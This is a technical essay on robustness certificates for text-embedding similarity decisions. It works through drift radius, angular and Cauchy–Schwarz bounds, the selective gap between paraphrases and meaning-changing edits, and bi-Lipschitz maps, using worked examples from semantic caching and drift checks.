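# Lipschitz-style robustness certificates for text embeddings: stability under paraphrase and sensitivity to changes of meaning

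## Similarity decisions and what a certificate would guarantee

A text embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a trained model computes from a piece of text. Search engines, chatbots and data-cleaning pipelines use embeddings to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. They compute a similarity score for the pair and accept it if the score reaches a fixed threshold. A robustness certificate for such a decision is a proof that the decision stays the same for every change to the text in a stated set. Research on these certificates began mostly with image classifiers, and much of it relies on Lipschitz continuity, a property that limits how much a function's output can change when its input changes slightly. Text is an added difficulty because some small changes to a sentence should reverse the decision, even though others of the same size should not.

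### From a sentence to a vector

An encoder, written E, is the model that turns text into an embedding. Baidya (2026) describes the steps in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*. The encoder first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The layers of a transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, then compute a vector for each token. A mechanism called self-attention mixes in information from the surrounding tokens, so "dose" in a prescription gets a different vector from "dose" in "a dose of bad luck". The encoder then pools the token vectors into one, most often by averaging them, so the embeddings of a seven-word sentence and a long paragraph have the same number of entries.

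Most systems then rescale the result to length 1. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) treats this rescaling as standard practice, and OpenAI's embedding service does it by default, according to the company's *Embeddings FAQ*. Every embedding is then a point on a sphere of radius 1, so embeddings differ only in direction.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles, −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1 it equals the dot product (multiply the matching entries and add up), which is how *StaRSE* (2026), a compact Russian encoder, scores a pair. Expanding the square gives the link between similarity and ordinary distance:

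‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2⟨u, v⟩ = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

For unit vectors, a cosine of 0.96 means a squared distance of 0.08 and a distance of 0.28, out of a maximum of 2. Cosine and distance always rank pairs in the same order of similarity, but cosines near 1 make vectors look closer than they are. A cosine of 0.96 seems only 4% short of identical.

### The threshold

A similarity decision accepts a pair of texts x and y if their cosine similarity, cos(E(x), E(y)), is at least a threshold θ. The decision margin is the distance between that similarity and θ.

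Answer caching is one use of this rule. Running a large language model takes time and money, so a service may store its answers and reuse them. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that has answered "Which city is Canada's capital?" and then receives "What is the capital of Canada?" The strings differ, so a search for an exact match fails. A semantic cache embeds the new question, finds the nearest stored question and returns the stored answer if the similarity reaches the threshold. If the threshold is too low, users get answers to questions they did not ask, and if it is too high, the service pays for unnecessary model calls. The cache in *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) has a default threshold of 0.90. "Weather India" and "India weather forecast" typically have a similarity of about 0.94, so the cache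 treats them as a match, with a margin of about 0.04.

Retrieval systems apply the same rule to a query and a collection of documents, or return the few highest-scoring documents. Deduplication deletes a document whose similarity to another is too high. A drift check compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their similarity is too low. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, collected such thresholds from working software, including LlamaIndex and LangChain, two toolkits for building applications on language models.

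| Where | Question the threshold has to settle | Cosine threshold | As a distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache in *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* | May a stored answer serve this query? | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| LlamaIndex answer grader (Frias) | Is this answer correct? | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| LangChain redundancy filter (Frias) | Is this document redundant? | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Production drift guard (Frias) | Is this still the same instruction? | 0.60 | 0.89 |

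These numbers do not carry over from one encoder to another. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cleaned a very large web corpus for training language models. They point out that the score depends on how an encoder spreads its vectors, so the same cutoff picks out very different degrees of likeness in different encoders. Even among pairs scoring between 0.99 and 1.00, they measured a false positive rate of 37.5% for the usual pair-by-pair rule.

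### Two demands on one sentence

A nurse might reword the instruction "The dose must not exceed 20 mg" as "Do not give more than 20 mg", which keeps only three of the original seven words but all of the meaning. A typo that turned "20" into "200" would change only one word but permit a tenfold overdose.

A drift check for this instruction should give the same result after the rewording, so the rewording should move the embedding only slightly. The check should also detect the edit to 200 mg, which requires the embedding to move far enough to cross a threshold.

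Encoders can fail both demands at once. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a long sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars, in which "may be available" becomes "may very well be available". The two versions score 0.96 with the SONAR encoder. Negating one of them raises the score to 0.98. The harmless insertion therefore produces a distance of 0.28 and the negation only 0.20, so every threshold that accepts the rewording also accepts the negation. This single example from one encoder shows that the failure can happen, but not how often.

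There is broader evidence for numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 questions, each with two answers that differ only in a figure. One asks "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and offers an investor with a 20% stake and the same investor with a 5% stake. They checked which answer each of 13 encoders placed nearer to the question. On average, it was the right answer 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This task is harder than a drift check because the encoder has to put 20% on the correct side of 15%, while a drift check only requires the embeddings for 20 mg and 200 mg to be far enough apart. The result therefore does not prove that the two dose sentences are indistinguishable, but it gives little reason to trust an untested encoder with them.

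### Lipschitz constants and the margin

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

for all inputs u and v. The output then never moves more than L times as far as the input. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, call the constant global if the inequality holds everywhere; a local constant only has to work within some region, for instance near one input. Squaring a number shows the difference. Over the whole number line no constant works, because the curve keeps getting steeper, but between −1 and 1 the constant 2 is enough. Transformers have a similar trouble. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain, a standard self-attention layer multiplies its input by itself, and no global constant exists for it.

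A known constant turns a margin into a guarantee. Suppose the score s(x) lies above the threshold θ by a margin m, and s has Lipschitz constant L. For any x′ closer to x than m/L,

s(x′) ≥ s(x) − L·d(x, x′) > s(x) − m = θ,

so the decision cannot change within the radius m/L. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a rejected pair. For a classifier that picks the highest of several scores, Brau and colleagues divide the gap between the top two by √2·L under ordinary Euclidean distance, because one score can fall while the other rises. Once L is known, the radius costs a single run of the model.

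A similarity decision has two stages, and the second is much easier to certify. In that stage, the software compares an embedding with a fixed vector of length 1. The Lipschitz constant is 1 because the cosine never changes by more than the embedding moves, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as in a proof in *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026). The weather query, with its margin of 0.04, is therefore safe as long as its embedding moves less than 0.04. This radius is cautious. On the sphere, a vector that starts at cosine 0.94 has to travel about 0.10 to reach 0.90, so a local calculation here more than doubles the radius.

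Most of the uncertainty is in the first stage, from text to embedding. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, calls stability under rewording a "local Lipschitz-style property" and gives an example in which paraphrasing the query lowers a similarity from 0.84 to 0.71. The embedding must have moved by at least 0.13 for this to happen. In another example, a synonym moves the embedding by 0.35 while the margin is 0.10. Koomullil concludes that the ranking of documents has changed, but the inequality shows only that the ranking is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

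### Tests, statistical guarantees and certificates

If an engineer tests forty rewordings of the dose instruction and gets the same decision each time, the result covers only those forty, and the forty-first may still fail. Brau and colleagues describe the same problem with image classifiers. Researchers repeatedly proposed defences against deliberately altered inputs and showed that they withstood the known attacks, but stronger attacks later broke them.

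A statistical guarantee limits how often failures occur, under stated assumptions about where the inputs come from. In Schroeder and colleagues' cache, the operator sets a maximum error rate δ. For each stored question, the cache fits a curve relating similarity to the probability that the stored answer is correct. It uses a conservative estimate from this curve and calls the language model often enough to keep the probability of a correct reply at least 1 − δ.

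In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) state that the curve-fitting cache's formal guarantee holds only if the curve has the right shape and the queries are independent draws from one distribution. They also tested a simpler method, which calibrates one threshold on the first tenth of the queries and then freezes it. On a stream whose topics arrived in sorted order, with a 1% limit on errors, this method's error rate ended at 11.4 to 12.5 times the limit. The curve-fitting cache stayed within the limit on the same stream, though its formal guarantee did not cover that case.

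Cui and colleagues show that random auditing can weaken the dependence on the stream. If the cache sends a random share of its would-be hits to the model, the errors found in those audits give an unbiased running estimate of the errors it has served, regardless of the order in which queries arrive. But an error rate describes the whole stream, so an operator who keeps it below 1% still cannot tell whether the dose question is among the failures.

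A certificate rules out failure for every member of a stated set, without assuming which members are likely. For images, the set is usually everything within some distance of the original picture. For the dose instruction, it could be a written list of thirty rewordings. Checking every entry on a finite list proves the property for that list, so a test and a certificate differ less for text than it first appears. For a certificate, someone has fixed the list and the property in advance, and another person can check the result. The bound for declared paraphrases also lets one measurement of drift serve for every document the instruction might be compared with.

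Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate establishes only that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. For example, a drift check could accept 200 mg as a faithful version of 20 mg, and the certificate for that decision could still be valid.

### Why text is harder than images

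The margin argument requires a distance between inputs. For images of the same size, the obvious choice is a distance between their lists of pixel values. A pixel value can change by a thousandth, and a small enough change is invisible, so few people would object to treating all images within a tiny ball of pixel changes as the same picture.

Sentences have no such ball around them. They are discrete, so nothing lies a thousandth of the way from "20 mg" to "200 mg", and they vary in length, so we cannot subtract one text from another entry by entry. Brau and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to count edits. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, and researchers have certified text classifiers up to a given number of such edits. This distance makes sense for typing errors, but it does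 not track the meaning of the dose instruction. Inserting a single zero produces 200 mg, while the nurse's rewording takes more than a dozen character edits. A certificate with a radius of one character would guarantee that the decision stays the same when the zero turns the dose into an overdose, and it would not cover the rewording.

Even with a better formula, people would still disagree about what counts as the same meaning. When Li and colleagues clean web data, they treat pages that share a template and differ only in local values, such as tax-rate pages for different jurisdictions, as redundant copies to remove. In a prescription, the local value matters most. Koomullil therefore replaces the general distance between texts with two finite lists of edits, declared in advance for each text. One list contains edits that keep the meaning, such as synonyms or a change from active to passive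 voice, and the other contains edits that change it, such as a negation, a swapped name or a different quantity. Software can then measure how far the edits on each list move the embedding and compare the two. A person still has to decide which list each edit belongs on, for example that changing a dose to 200 mg changes the meaning.

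## The proof that bounded paraphrase drift keeps a decision stable

Once someone has listed the rewordings that keep a text's meaning, the rest of the argument is geometry. Call the text x and the list its meaning-preserving family, G_inv(x). Software embeds the text and every entry on the list, then records the largest distance it finds:

R_inv = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, taken over every x′ in G_inv(x)

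This number is the drift radius. For the dose instruction with thirty rewordings, measuring it takes 31 runs of the encoder. Koomullil proves that none of the thirty can change the instruction's similarity to any document by more than R_inv.

### The robust similarity bound

Write u for the embedding of the original text, v for the embedding of a listed rewording and d for the embedding of a document, all of length 1. The two similarities are the dot products ⟨u, d⟩ and ⟨v, d⟩. Subtracting one from the other gives ⟨u − v, d⟩, the dot product of the drift with the document. A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied together and then by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. That cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the result can never exceed the product of the lengths, which is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Therefore

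|⟨u, d⟩ − ⟨v, d⟩| = |⟨u − v, d⟩| ≤ ‖u − v‖ · ‖d‖ ≤ R_inv

The last step uses the fact that d has length 1 and that no listed rewording drifts farther than R_inv.

Suppose the software accepts the original pair with a decision margin m, so its similarity is θ + m. Every rewording then has a similarity of at least θ + m − R_inv, so the software still accepts the pair if m is at least R_inv. For a rejected pair, m must be strictly larger than R_inv, because a similarity exactly equal to θ counts as acceptance. Koomullil requires a strictly larger margin in both cases and states the inequality in squares so that a proof checker can work with fractions.

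The proof doesn't require knowing how the encoder works or was trained, so it also applies to a model behind a paid service that only returns vectors. If an auditor objects that the list of rewordings is too short, adding more can only raise R_inv or leave it unchanged, so a longer list never makes the guarantee look stronger.

### An example in the plane

A two-dimensional example shows where the bound is loose. A query lies on the unit circle at 0°, its two rewordings at 4° and 7°, and a document at −33°. The similarity threshold is 0.75.

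The query's similarity to the document is cos 33° = 0.839, which leaves a margin of 0.089. The straight-line distance between two points on the unit circle separated by an angle ρ is 2 sin(ρ/2), so the rewordings have drifted by 0.070 and 0.122. The drift radius is the larger figure, 0.122, which exceeds the margin. The bound therefore guarantees a similarity of only 0.839 − 0.122 = 0.717, which is too low to certify the decision.

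Yet the decision is stable, because the software accepts both rewordings, which are 37° and 40° from the document, with similarities of 0.799 and 0.766. If the list had contained only the rewording at 4°, the bound would have been good enough, since 0.070 is less than 0.089.

### The angular bound

Measuring drift along the circle instead of straight across it repairs the example. Let α be the angle between the query and the document, and ρ the angle between the query and a rewording. Split the document's vector into a part along the query u and a part at right angles to it, and do the same for the rewording:

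d = cos α · u + sin α · a

v = cos ρ · u + sin ρ · b

Here a and b have length 1 and are perpendicular to u. When we multiply the two expressions out, the mixed terms vanish:

⟨v, d⟩ = cos α cos ρ + sin α sin ρ · ⟨a, b⟩

The only unknown is ⟨a, b⟩, which records whether the rewording has moved toward the document or away from it. It lies between −1 and 1. Putting in those two extremes and using the addition formulas for cosines gives

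cos(α + ρ) ≤ ⟨v, d⟩ ≤ cos(α − ρ)

An accepted pair is therefore safe if α plus the largest listed drift angle is at most arccos θ, the angle at the threshold. A rejected pair is safe if α minus that drift angle is greater than arccos θ. In the example, 33° + 7° = 40°, and cos 40° = 0.766 is above the threshold of 0.75, so the angular bound certifies the decision. The bound is exact here because the 7° rewording moves directly away from the document.

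Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derived the same limits for a different purpose, which was to let a search engine skip documents that cannot be among the results. Schubert starts from the fact that angles obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The quantity often called cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine, does not obey it. Straight-line distances do, and they give another lower limit on similarity. In the plane example this limit is 0.762, which is also enough for a certificate, but it is never better than the angular limit. Schubert compared the two over an even grid of input similarities, keeping the cases in which neither limit was negative. The average guaranteed similarity was 0.312 with angles and 0.245 with straight lines.

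A little more trigonometry shows how much the original bound gives away. The largest loss of similarity that the angular bound allows is

cos α − cos(α + ρ) = 2 sin(ρ/2) · sin(α + ρ/2) = R_inv · sin(α + ρ/2)

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the loss is the full R_inv, without the sine factor. Including the sine, which is 0.595 in the example, lowers the maximum possible loss from 0.122 to 0.073. The sine reaches 1 only when the document is almost perpendicular to the query. So only documents that have almost nothing in common with the query can lose the full R_inv, and these already score far below any threshold in ordinary use.

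The two bounds differ most at strict thresholds. For a pair with a similarity of 0.97 and a threshold of 0.95, which the LangChain redundancy filter uses, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound allows a drift of 0.02, while the angular bound allows 0.072. The angular bound requires only a couple of extra trigonometric functions, so there is little reason to use the weaker bound for a threshold decision, except that it keeps the arithmetic simple enough for a proof checker.

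### When both texts can change

So far the document has stayed fixed. In a semantic cache, users can phrase both the stored question and the new one in many ways, and a deduplication filter faces the same problem with documents. Suppose each text has its own list of rewordings, with drift radii R_x and R_y. Let u become u′ and the second embedding w become w′. Adding and subtracting ⟨u′, w⟩ splits the change in similarity into two parts:

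⟨u, w⟩ − ⟨u′, w′⟩ = ⟨u − u′, w⟩ + ⟨u′, w − w′⟩

Because w and u′ both have length 1, the first part is at most R_x and the second at most R_y by Cauchy–Schwarz. A margin greater than R_x + R_y therefore keeps the decision unchanged for every combination of rewordings. Thirty rewordings on each side give 900 pairs, but checking this condition requires only sixty drift measurements and the original similarity.

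The angles add in the same way, so the guaranteed similarity is cos(α + ρ_x + ρ_y). The threshold of 0.75 corresponds to 41.4°, and the angles in the plane example already total 40°, which leaves at most 1.4° for drift in the document's rewordings. If they drift by 1°, the guaranteed similarity is cos 41° = 0.755 and the certificate holds. If they drift by 2°, it falls to 0.743 and the certificate fails.

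### Ranking two documents

A search engine often has no threshold and simply returns the documents with the highest scores. A rewording then matters only if it changes their order. Let A and B be the embeddings of two documents, with A ahead. The gap between their scores is ⟨u, A − B⟩, and after the rewording it is ⟨v, A − B⟩. The same inequality as before gives

|⟨u, A − B⟩ − ⟨v, A − B⟩| ≤ R_inv · ‖A − B‖ ≤ 2 R_inv

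The last step holds because two points on a sphere of radius 1 are at most 2 apart. If the similarity between the two documents is not negative, the factor is at most √2.

Using the actual distance between the documents can certify an order that the general version cannot. A second document in the plane at −40° has a similarity of 0.766 to the query, 0.073 less than the document at −33°. This gap is smaller than 2 R_inv = 0.244, so the general version gives no certificate. But the two documents are only 0.122 apart, so the gap can change by at most R_inv times that distance, 0.122 × 0.122 = 0.015, which is too little to reverse their order.

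If the rival is instead at 35°, on the same side as the rewordings, it scores 0.819 and trails by only 0.020. The two documents are 1.118 apart, so the gap between their scores could change by up to 0.137, which is too much for the bound to certify the decision. The decision does change for the rewording at 7°, where the rival wins by 0.883 to 0.766.

Nearby documents are safer because drift tends to raise or lower their scores together. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) makes this point about a different disturbance, the rounding of stored numbers to save memory. A disturbance of any size that changes all the scores by the same amount leaves every ranking intact, but it can still move a score across a fixed threshold.

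*PAGR* (2026) proves that if no score changes by more than ε, the top k documents stay the same whenever the score gap between places k and k + 1 is greater than 2ε, though their order may change. Setting ε = R_inv gives the paraphrase version. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Efficient Visual Document Retrieval* (2026) gives each document its own limit on score change, so A stays ahead of B if the gap between them exceeds ε_A + ε_B. If the documents are reworded too, each limit is the query's drift radius plus the document's, so A stays ahead if the gap exceeds 2 R_inv + R_A + R_B.

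Classifiers that assign an input to the nearest of several reference vectors (prototypes) raise the same problem. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022) calculate how far an image's embedding can move before another prototype becomes the nearest. For prototypes of length 1, the correct distance is the score gap divided by ‖A − B‖, which is the ranking condition rearranged. (Their printed formula squares the norm in the denominator, which does not give a distance.) In *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension*, Torres and Mills (2026) measure distance differently for each prototype, so they need a more general rule. They divide the difference between the distances to the two prototypes by the sum of two Lipschitz constants. Under ordinary distance, this rule certifies less drift. For the documents at −33° and −40°, it certifies 0.058,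 whereas dividing the score gap by the distance between the documents certifies 0.595.

### What the bound buys

A simpler way to certify the plane example is to compute the similarity of each rewording to the document and check that both reach 0.75. Both do, since the lower value is 0.766. This direct check gives the exact answer, so it is always at least as good as any bound based on R_inv. It also needs no extra encoder runs, because measuring R_inv already requires embedding the rewordings. The bound therefore has no advantage for a single known document.

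The bound is useful because R_inv does not depend on the document. Consider a query with thirty rewordings and a collection of a million documents. Checking every rewording against every document takes thirty million similarity calculations, and each document added later requires thirty more. The bound takes thirty distances, plus the million similarities that an exhaustive search computes anyway. It also covers documents not yet written, and the drift can be measured without seeing the collection.

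*Caching Historical Embeddings in Conversational Search* (Frieder, Mele and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses the same kind of shortcut. It keeps the documents retrieved for an earlier question and tries to answer follow-up questions from them. Suppose the farthest of these documents is 0.9 from the earlier question. Every document outside the cache is then at least that far away. If the new question is 0.3 from the old one, then by the triangle inequality every uncached document is at least 0.6 from the new question. Any cached document closer than 0.6 is therefore closer than every uncached document, and the system can establish this bound by computing only the distance between the two questions. In tests on recorded conversations, the cache answered between 65% and 75% of the questions. However, the system does not check that every document it returns lies within the guaranteed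 distance, so the proof may cover only some of its results.

For a threshold decision, the bound sorts a collection into three groups. Some documents are safely above the threshold, some are safely below it, and the rest are undecided. Koomullil proposes this partition but requires a similarity to differ from the threshold by more than 2 R_inv. That is twice as strict as the theorem requires. The factor of 2 belongs to rankings, where two scores can move in opposite directions, but a threshold does not move. With the plane example's threshold of 0.75 and drift of 7°, the choice of rule matters a great deal:

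| Rule | Similarities left undecided |
|---|---|
| Koomullil's partition, 2 R_inv | 0.506 to 0.994 |
| Robust similarity bound, R_inv | 0.628 to 0.872 |
| Angular bound | 0.664 to 0.825 |

Under Koomullil's rule, almost every document that a search could plausibly return is undecided. The angular bound makes the undecided range about a third as wide. An engineer can then enumerate the rewordings only for documents in that range and get the exact answer for every document, with a small part of the computation that full enumeration would take.

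### The price of covering every direction

A single number that works for every document must work for the least favourable one. The drift radius measures how far the rewordings moved but not in which direction, so we must assume in the proof that they moved directly away from the document.

Suppose we add a third rewording to the plane example, at −9°. It moves toward the document, which raises the similarity to cos 24° = 0.914, and all three rewordings pass easily. But it also increases the largest drift to 9°, and the angular bound has to allow for a document on the opposite side. The bound therefore guarantees a similarity of only cos 42° = 0.743, which is too low to certify the decision.

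Real embeddings have many more dimensions than a plane, and most directions are nearly at right angles to any given document. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes how cosines cluster around zero as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose a query's embedding has 768 entries and drifts by 7° in a random direction. The term ⟨a, b⟩ in the derivation is then typically within about 0.04 of zero. A similarity of 0.839 falls to about 0.832, a loss of less than 0.01. The angular bound allows a loss of 0.073, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound allows 0.122.

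The random calculation describes a typical direction and cannot replace the bound, because paraphrases do not move embeddings at random. A rewording that drops the one word a query shares with a document could well push the two apart. A small typical loss also does not make rankings stable, because the same concentration shrinks the gap between the best document and the runner-up, so smaller disturbances are enough to swap them. In Koomullil's experiments, the drift radius poorly predicted which paraphrases changed the top ten results.

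A certificate can be sharper if it tracks the direction of movement. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) takes this approach to a related ranking problem. To a first approximation, only the part of a movement that points along the query changes a candidate's score, however large the part at right angles is. The method therefore calculates a separate interval for each candidate's score and counts how many candidates could overtake the target. This requires the vectors on both sides of the comparison, which for paraphrases would mean giving up the guarantee for unseen documents.

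### In what sense the property is "Lipschitz-style"

The step from embedding to similarity has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the proof doesn't establish one for the step from text to embedding. R_inv limits how far the output moves over a finite list of inputs, not how far it moves per unit of change in the text.

Dividing each rewording's drift by its distance from the original, such as the number of character edits, gives a rate of drift. The largest of these rates is a Lipschitz constant for comparisons between the original and the listed texts. But any function has such a constant on a finite list of distinct inputs, however erratic it is elsewhere. If the nurse's rewording of the dose instruction takes a dozen character edits and moves the embedding by 0.12, the rate is 0.01 per edit. This rate doesn't limit the effect of one more edit. If the resulting text is not on the list, the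 embedding could move by any amount up to 2, the diameter of the sphere.

A true Lipschitz constant for the encoder would remove this restriction. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove for image classifiers that if a decision survives any movement of the embedding smaller than ε, and the encoder has Lipschitz constant L around the input, then the decision survives any change to the input smaller than ε/L. They point out that without L, a radius in embedding space gives no information about the input, because an unconstrained network can turn a tiny change in the input into an enormous change in the embedding. Their training method encourages a small constant by testing random noise around the training images, so they describe the robustness as empirical rather than certified.

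Pautov and colleagues obtain a Lipschitz constant by averaging an encoder's embeddings of many noisy copies of an image. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged encoder's constant is √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80 when σ is 1. Sentences are discrete, so the same method could add noise only after the model has turned the words into vectors.

Koomullil acknowledges that, without a separate Lipschitz assumption about the encoder, the certificate constrains the text only over the declared family. But when combining the stages of a whole pipeline into one perturbation budget, Koomullil uses the drift radius, R_inv, as the embedding stage's margin. R_inv measures how much movement the declared rewordings cause, so an encoder whose rewordings drift farther can receive a larger budget, which is backwards. A sound calculation has to keep the drift radius separate from the decision margin, which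 determines how much movement the system can tolerate, and check that the radius is smaller.

The theorem also gives the same guarantee to any text outside the list whose embedding falls inside a ball of radius R_inv around the original embedding, whether or not that text means the same as the original. Checking whether a text's embedding falls inside the ball requires running the encoder on it.

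## Why meaning-changing edits must move the embedding

An encoder that maps every text to the same vector has a drift radius of zero. Every pair of texts then has a similarity of 1, no rewording can change a decision, and the robust similarity bound certifies every pair. But the encoder is useless because it gives the 20 mg instruction, the 200 mg instruction and a soup recipe the same embedding. Koomullil uses this example to argue that a low drift radius is worth little by itself. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with an image classifier whose output is the same for every picture, so neither a disturbance nor a different picture can change it.

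### The selective gap

To rule out such encoders, Koomullil measures a second list, the meaning-changing family G_sig(x). For the dose instruction, it might contain the versions with 200 mg and 2 mg and the version without "not". The sensitivity floor is the smallest distance that any of these edits moves the embedding:

R_sig = min ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, taken over every x′ in G_sig(x)

The selective gap compares this floor with the drift radius:

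Δ² = R_sig² − R_inv²

Despite the notation, Δ² can be negative. It is positive exactly when every listed meaning-changing edit moves the embedding farther than every listed rewording.

A positive gap is equivalent to the existence of a threshold that separates the two lists when the software compares each variant with the original text. For unit vectors, the cosine is 1 minus half the squared distance. The least similar rewording therefore has a similarity of 1 − R_inv²/2, and the most similar meaning-changing edit has 1 − R_sig²/2. A threshold θ accepts all the rewordings and rejects all the meaning-changing edits if

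1 − R_sig²/2 < θ ≤ 1 − R_inv²/2

Such a θ exists exactly when R_sig² is greater than R_inv². The thresholds that work form an interval of length Δ²/2, so a larger gap leaves more room to choose θ.

Suppose the query in the plane example has two meaning-changing edits, at 5° and 20°. The nearer edit determines R_sig, which is 0.087, so R_sig² is 0.0076. The rewording at 7° gives an R_inv² of 0.0149, so the gap is −0.0073. The edit at 5° has a similarity of 0.996 to the query, while the rewording at 7° has a similarity of only 0.993, so any threshold low enough to accept both rewordings also accepts this edit.

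The angular bound certified the decision about the document at −33° for every embedding within 7° of the query, which includes the edit at 5°. This edit's similarity to the document is cos 38° = 0.788, so the software accepts it. The certificate is valid, but it guarantees the wrong answer for this edit. The edit at 20° lies outside the certified region, and the software rejects it with a similarity of 0.602.

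Without the edit at 5°, the gap would be 0.106. This positive gap would keep the remaining edit out of the certified region, but it would not ensure that the software rejects it. If the edit moved the embedding to −20° instead of 20°, the gap would be the same, but the edit would be only 13° from the document, and its similarity of 0.974 would be higher than the original query's. The gap is therefore enough to analyze a drift check, which compares a text with its own variants. A search engine compares the variants with a third text, so its results also depend on the direction of movement.

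The robust similarity bound holds even without a positive gap, because its proof uses only R_inv. Koomullil says this when stating the theorem, although a later passage describes the bound as holding "whenever Δ² > 0". If the gap is negative, the stability guarantee still holds, but it also covers at least one text with a different meaning.

### Why the threshold may differ from text to text

The equivalence holds for one original text, or anchor, at a time. Suppose rewording one anchor moves its embedding by up to 7°, and the nearest meaning-changing edit moves it by 20°. Its working thresholds run from just above 0.940 to 0.993. A second anchor, perhaps a long paragraph in which one word makes little difference, has rewordings within 1° and its nearest meaning-changing edit at 5°. Its working thresholds run from just above 0.996 to 0.9998. Both gaps are positive, but no threshold works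 for both anchors. A threshold of 0.97 accepts the second anchor's meaning-changing edit, and a threshold of 0.998 rejects the first anchor's rewording at 7°.

One threshold works for a whole collection only if the smallest R_sig across all anchors exceeds the largest R_inv. One sensitive text and one insensitive text can break this condition even if every anchor's gap is positive. An operator of a system with one fixed threshold therefore learns little from an audit that reports the share of anchors with a positive gap.

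*Similarity Is Not Validity* states the same limit for a semantic cache. If a stored answer is wrong for one query and right for another, and the first query is at least as similar to the stored question as the second, every threshold that admits the second also admits the first. The paper argues that such pairs are common because correct and incorrect cache hits overlap in similarity. But if the hits come from many stored questions, they could overlap even if each question had a threshold that separated its correct hits from its incorrect ones. Proving that no threshold works for a particular stored question requires an incorrect hit that is at least as similar to that question as a correct one.

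### What longer lists do to the gap

A longer list of rewordings can never lower R_inv. R_sig is a minimum over the list of meaning-changing edits, so adding an edit to that list can never raise it. Enlarging either list can therefore never increase the gap.

This means that once an auditor finds one rewording that moves the embedding farther than one meaning-changing edit does, adding examples cannot make the gap positive, whereas a positive gap may turn negative with the next example. Someone can also make a negative gap positive by deleting entries. In the plane example, removing the rewording at 7° reduces R_inv² to 0.0049 and changes the gap from −0.0073 to 0.0027, although the encoder is the same. A reported gap therefore means little without the two lists used to compute it.

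### The limit of counting edits

A certificate that fixes the decision for every text within r edits of the original avoids the work of listing the texts to certify. If it covers a rewording that is k edits away, r must be at least k, so the certificate also fixes the decision for every meaning-changing edit within k edits of the original.

The proof doesn't depend on the encoder, so better training cannot remove the limit. The nurse's rewording of the dose instruction takes five word edits, while changing "20" to "200" takes one. A certificate with a radius large enough to cover the rewording would also cover the overdose, so it cannot exist if the model correctly rejects the overdose. For a model that handles this instruction correctly, the largest possible certified radius is zero, which covers only the original sentence.

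Other distances have the same problem. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different one. They prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each class, we could label any new input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Similarly, a distance between texts that always put rewordings closer than changes of meaning would already solve the problem we want the encoder to solve. A positive selective gap is the same condition restricted to one anchor and two finite lists, so software can check it.

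### Maps with a lower bound on movement

A Lipschitz constant limits movement only from above, and the encoder with a single output satisfies every such limit. Selective sensitivity also requires a minimum movement. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, study functions with both bounds. A function f is bi-Lipschitz if there are constants 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂ such that

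L₁‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L₂‖u − v‖

for all inputs u and v. The lower bound prevents different inputs from sharing an output, so the function has an inverse, and 1/L₁ is a Lipschitz constant for that inverse. The ratio L₂/L₁ is the distortion. If it is 1, the function scales all distances equally.

An upper bound alone gives no information about the lower one. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with matrices. A matrix's largest singular value is the most it stretches any vector, and its smallest is the least. A matrix that preserves the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.001 never increases a distance, but it almost erases any difference that is only in the second coordinate.

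A network can satisfy both bounds if each layer adds a correction g(u) to its input u, where g has a Lipschitz constant c below 1. By the triangle inequality, each layer then multiplies distances by at least 1 − c and at most 1 + c. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) uses such layers to make distances inside a network correspond to distances between its inputs. The bounds multiply from layer to layer, so with c = 0.5, the bounds for ten layers are only about 0.001 and 58. A smaller c tightens the bounds but brings each layer closer to copying its input.

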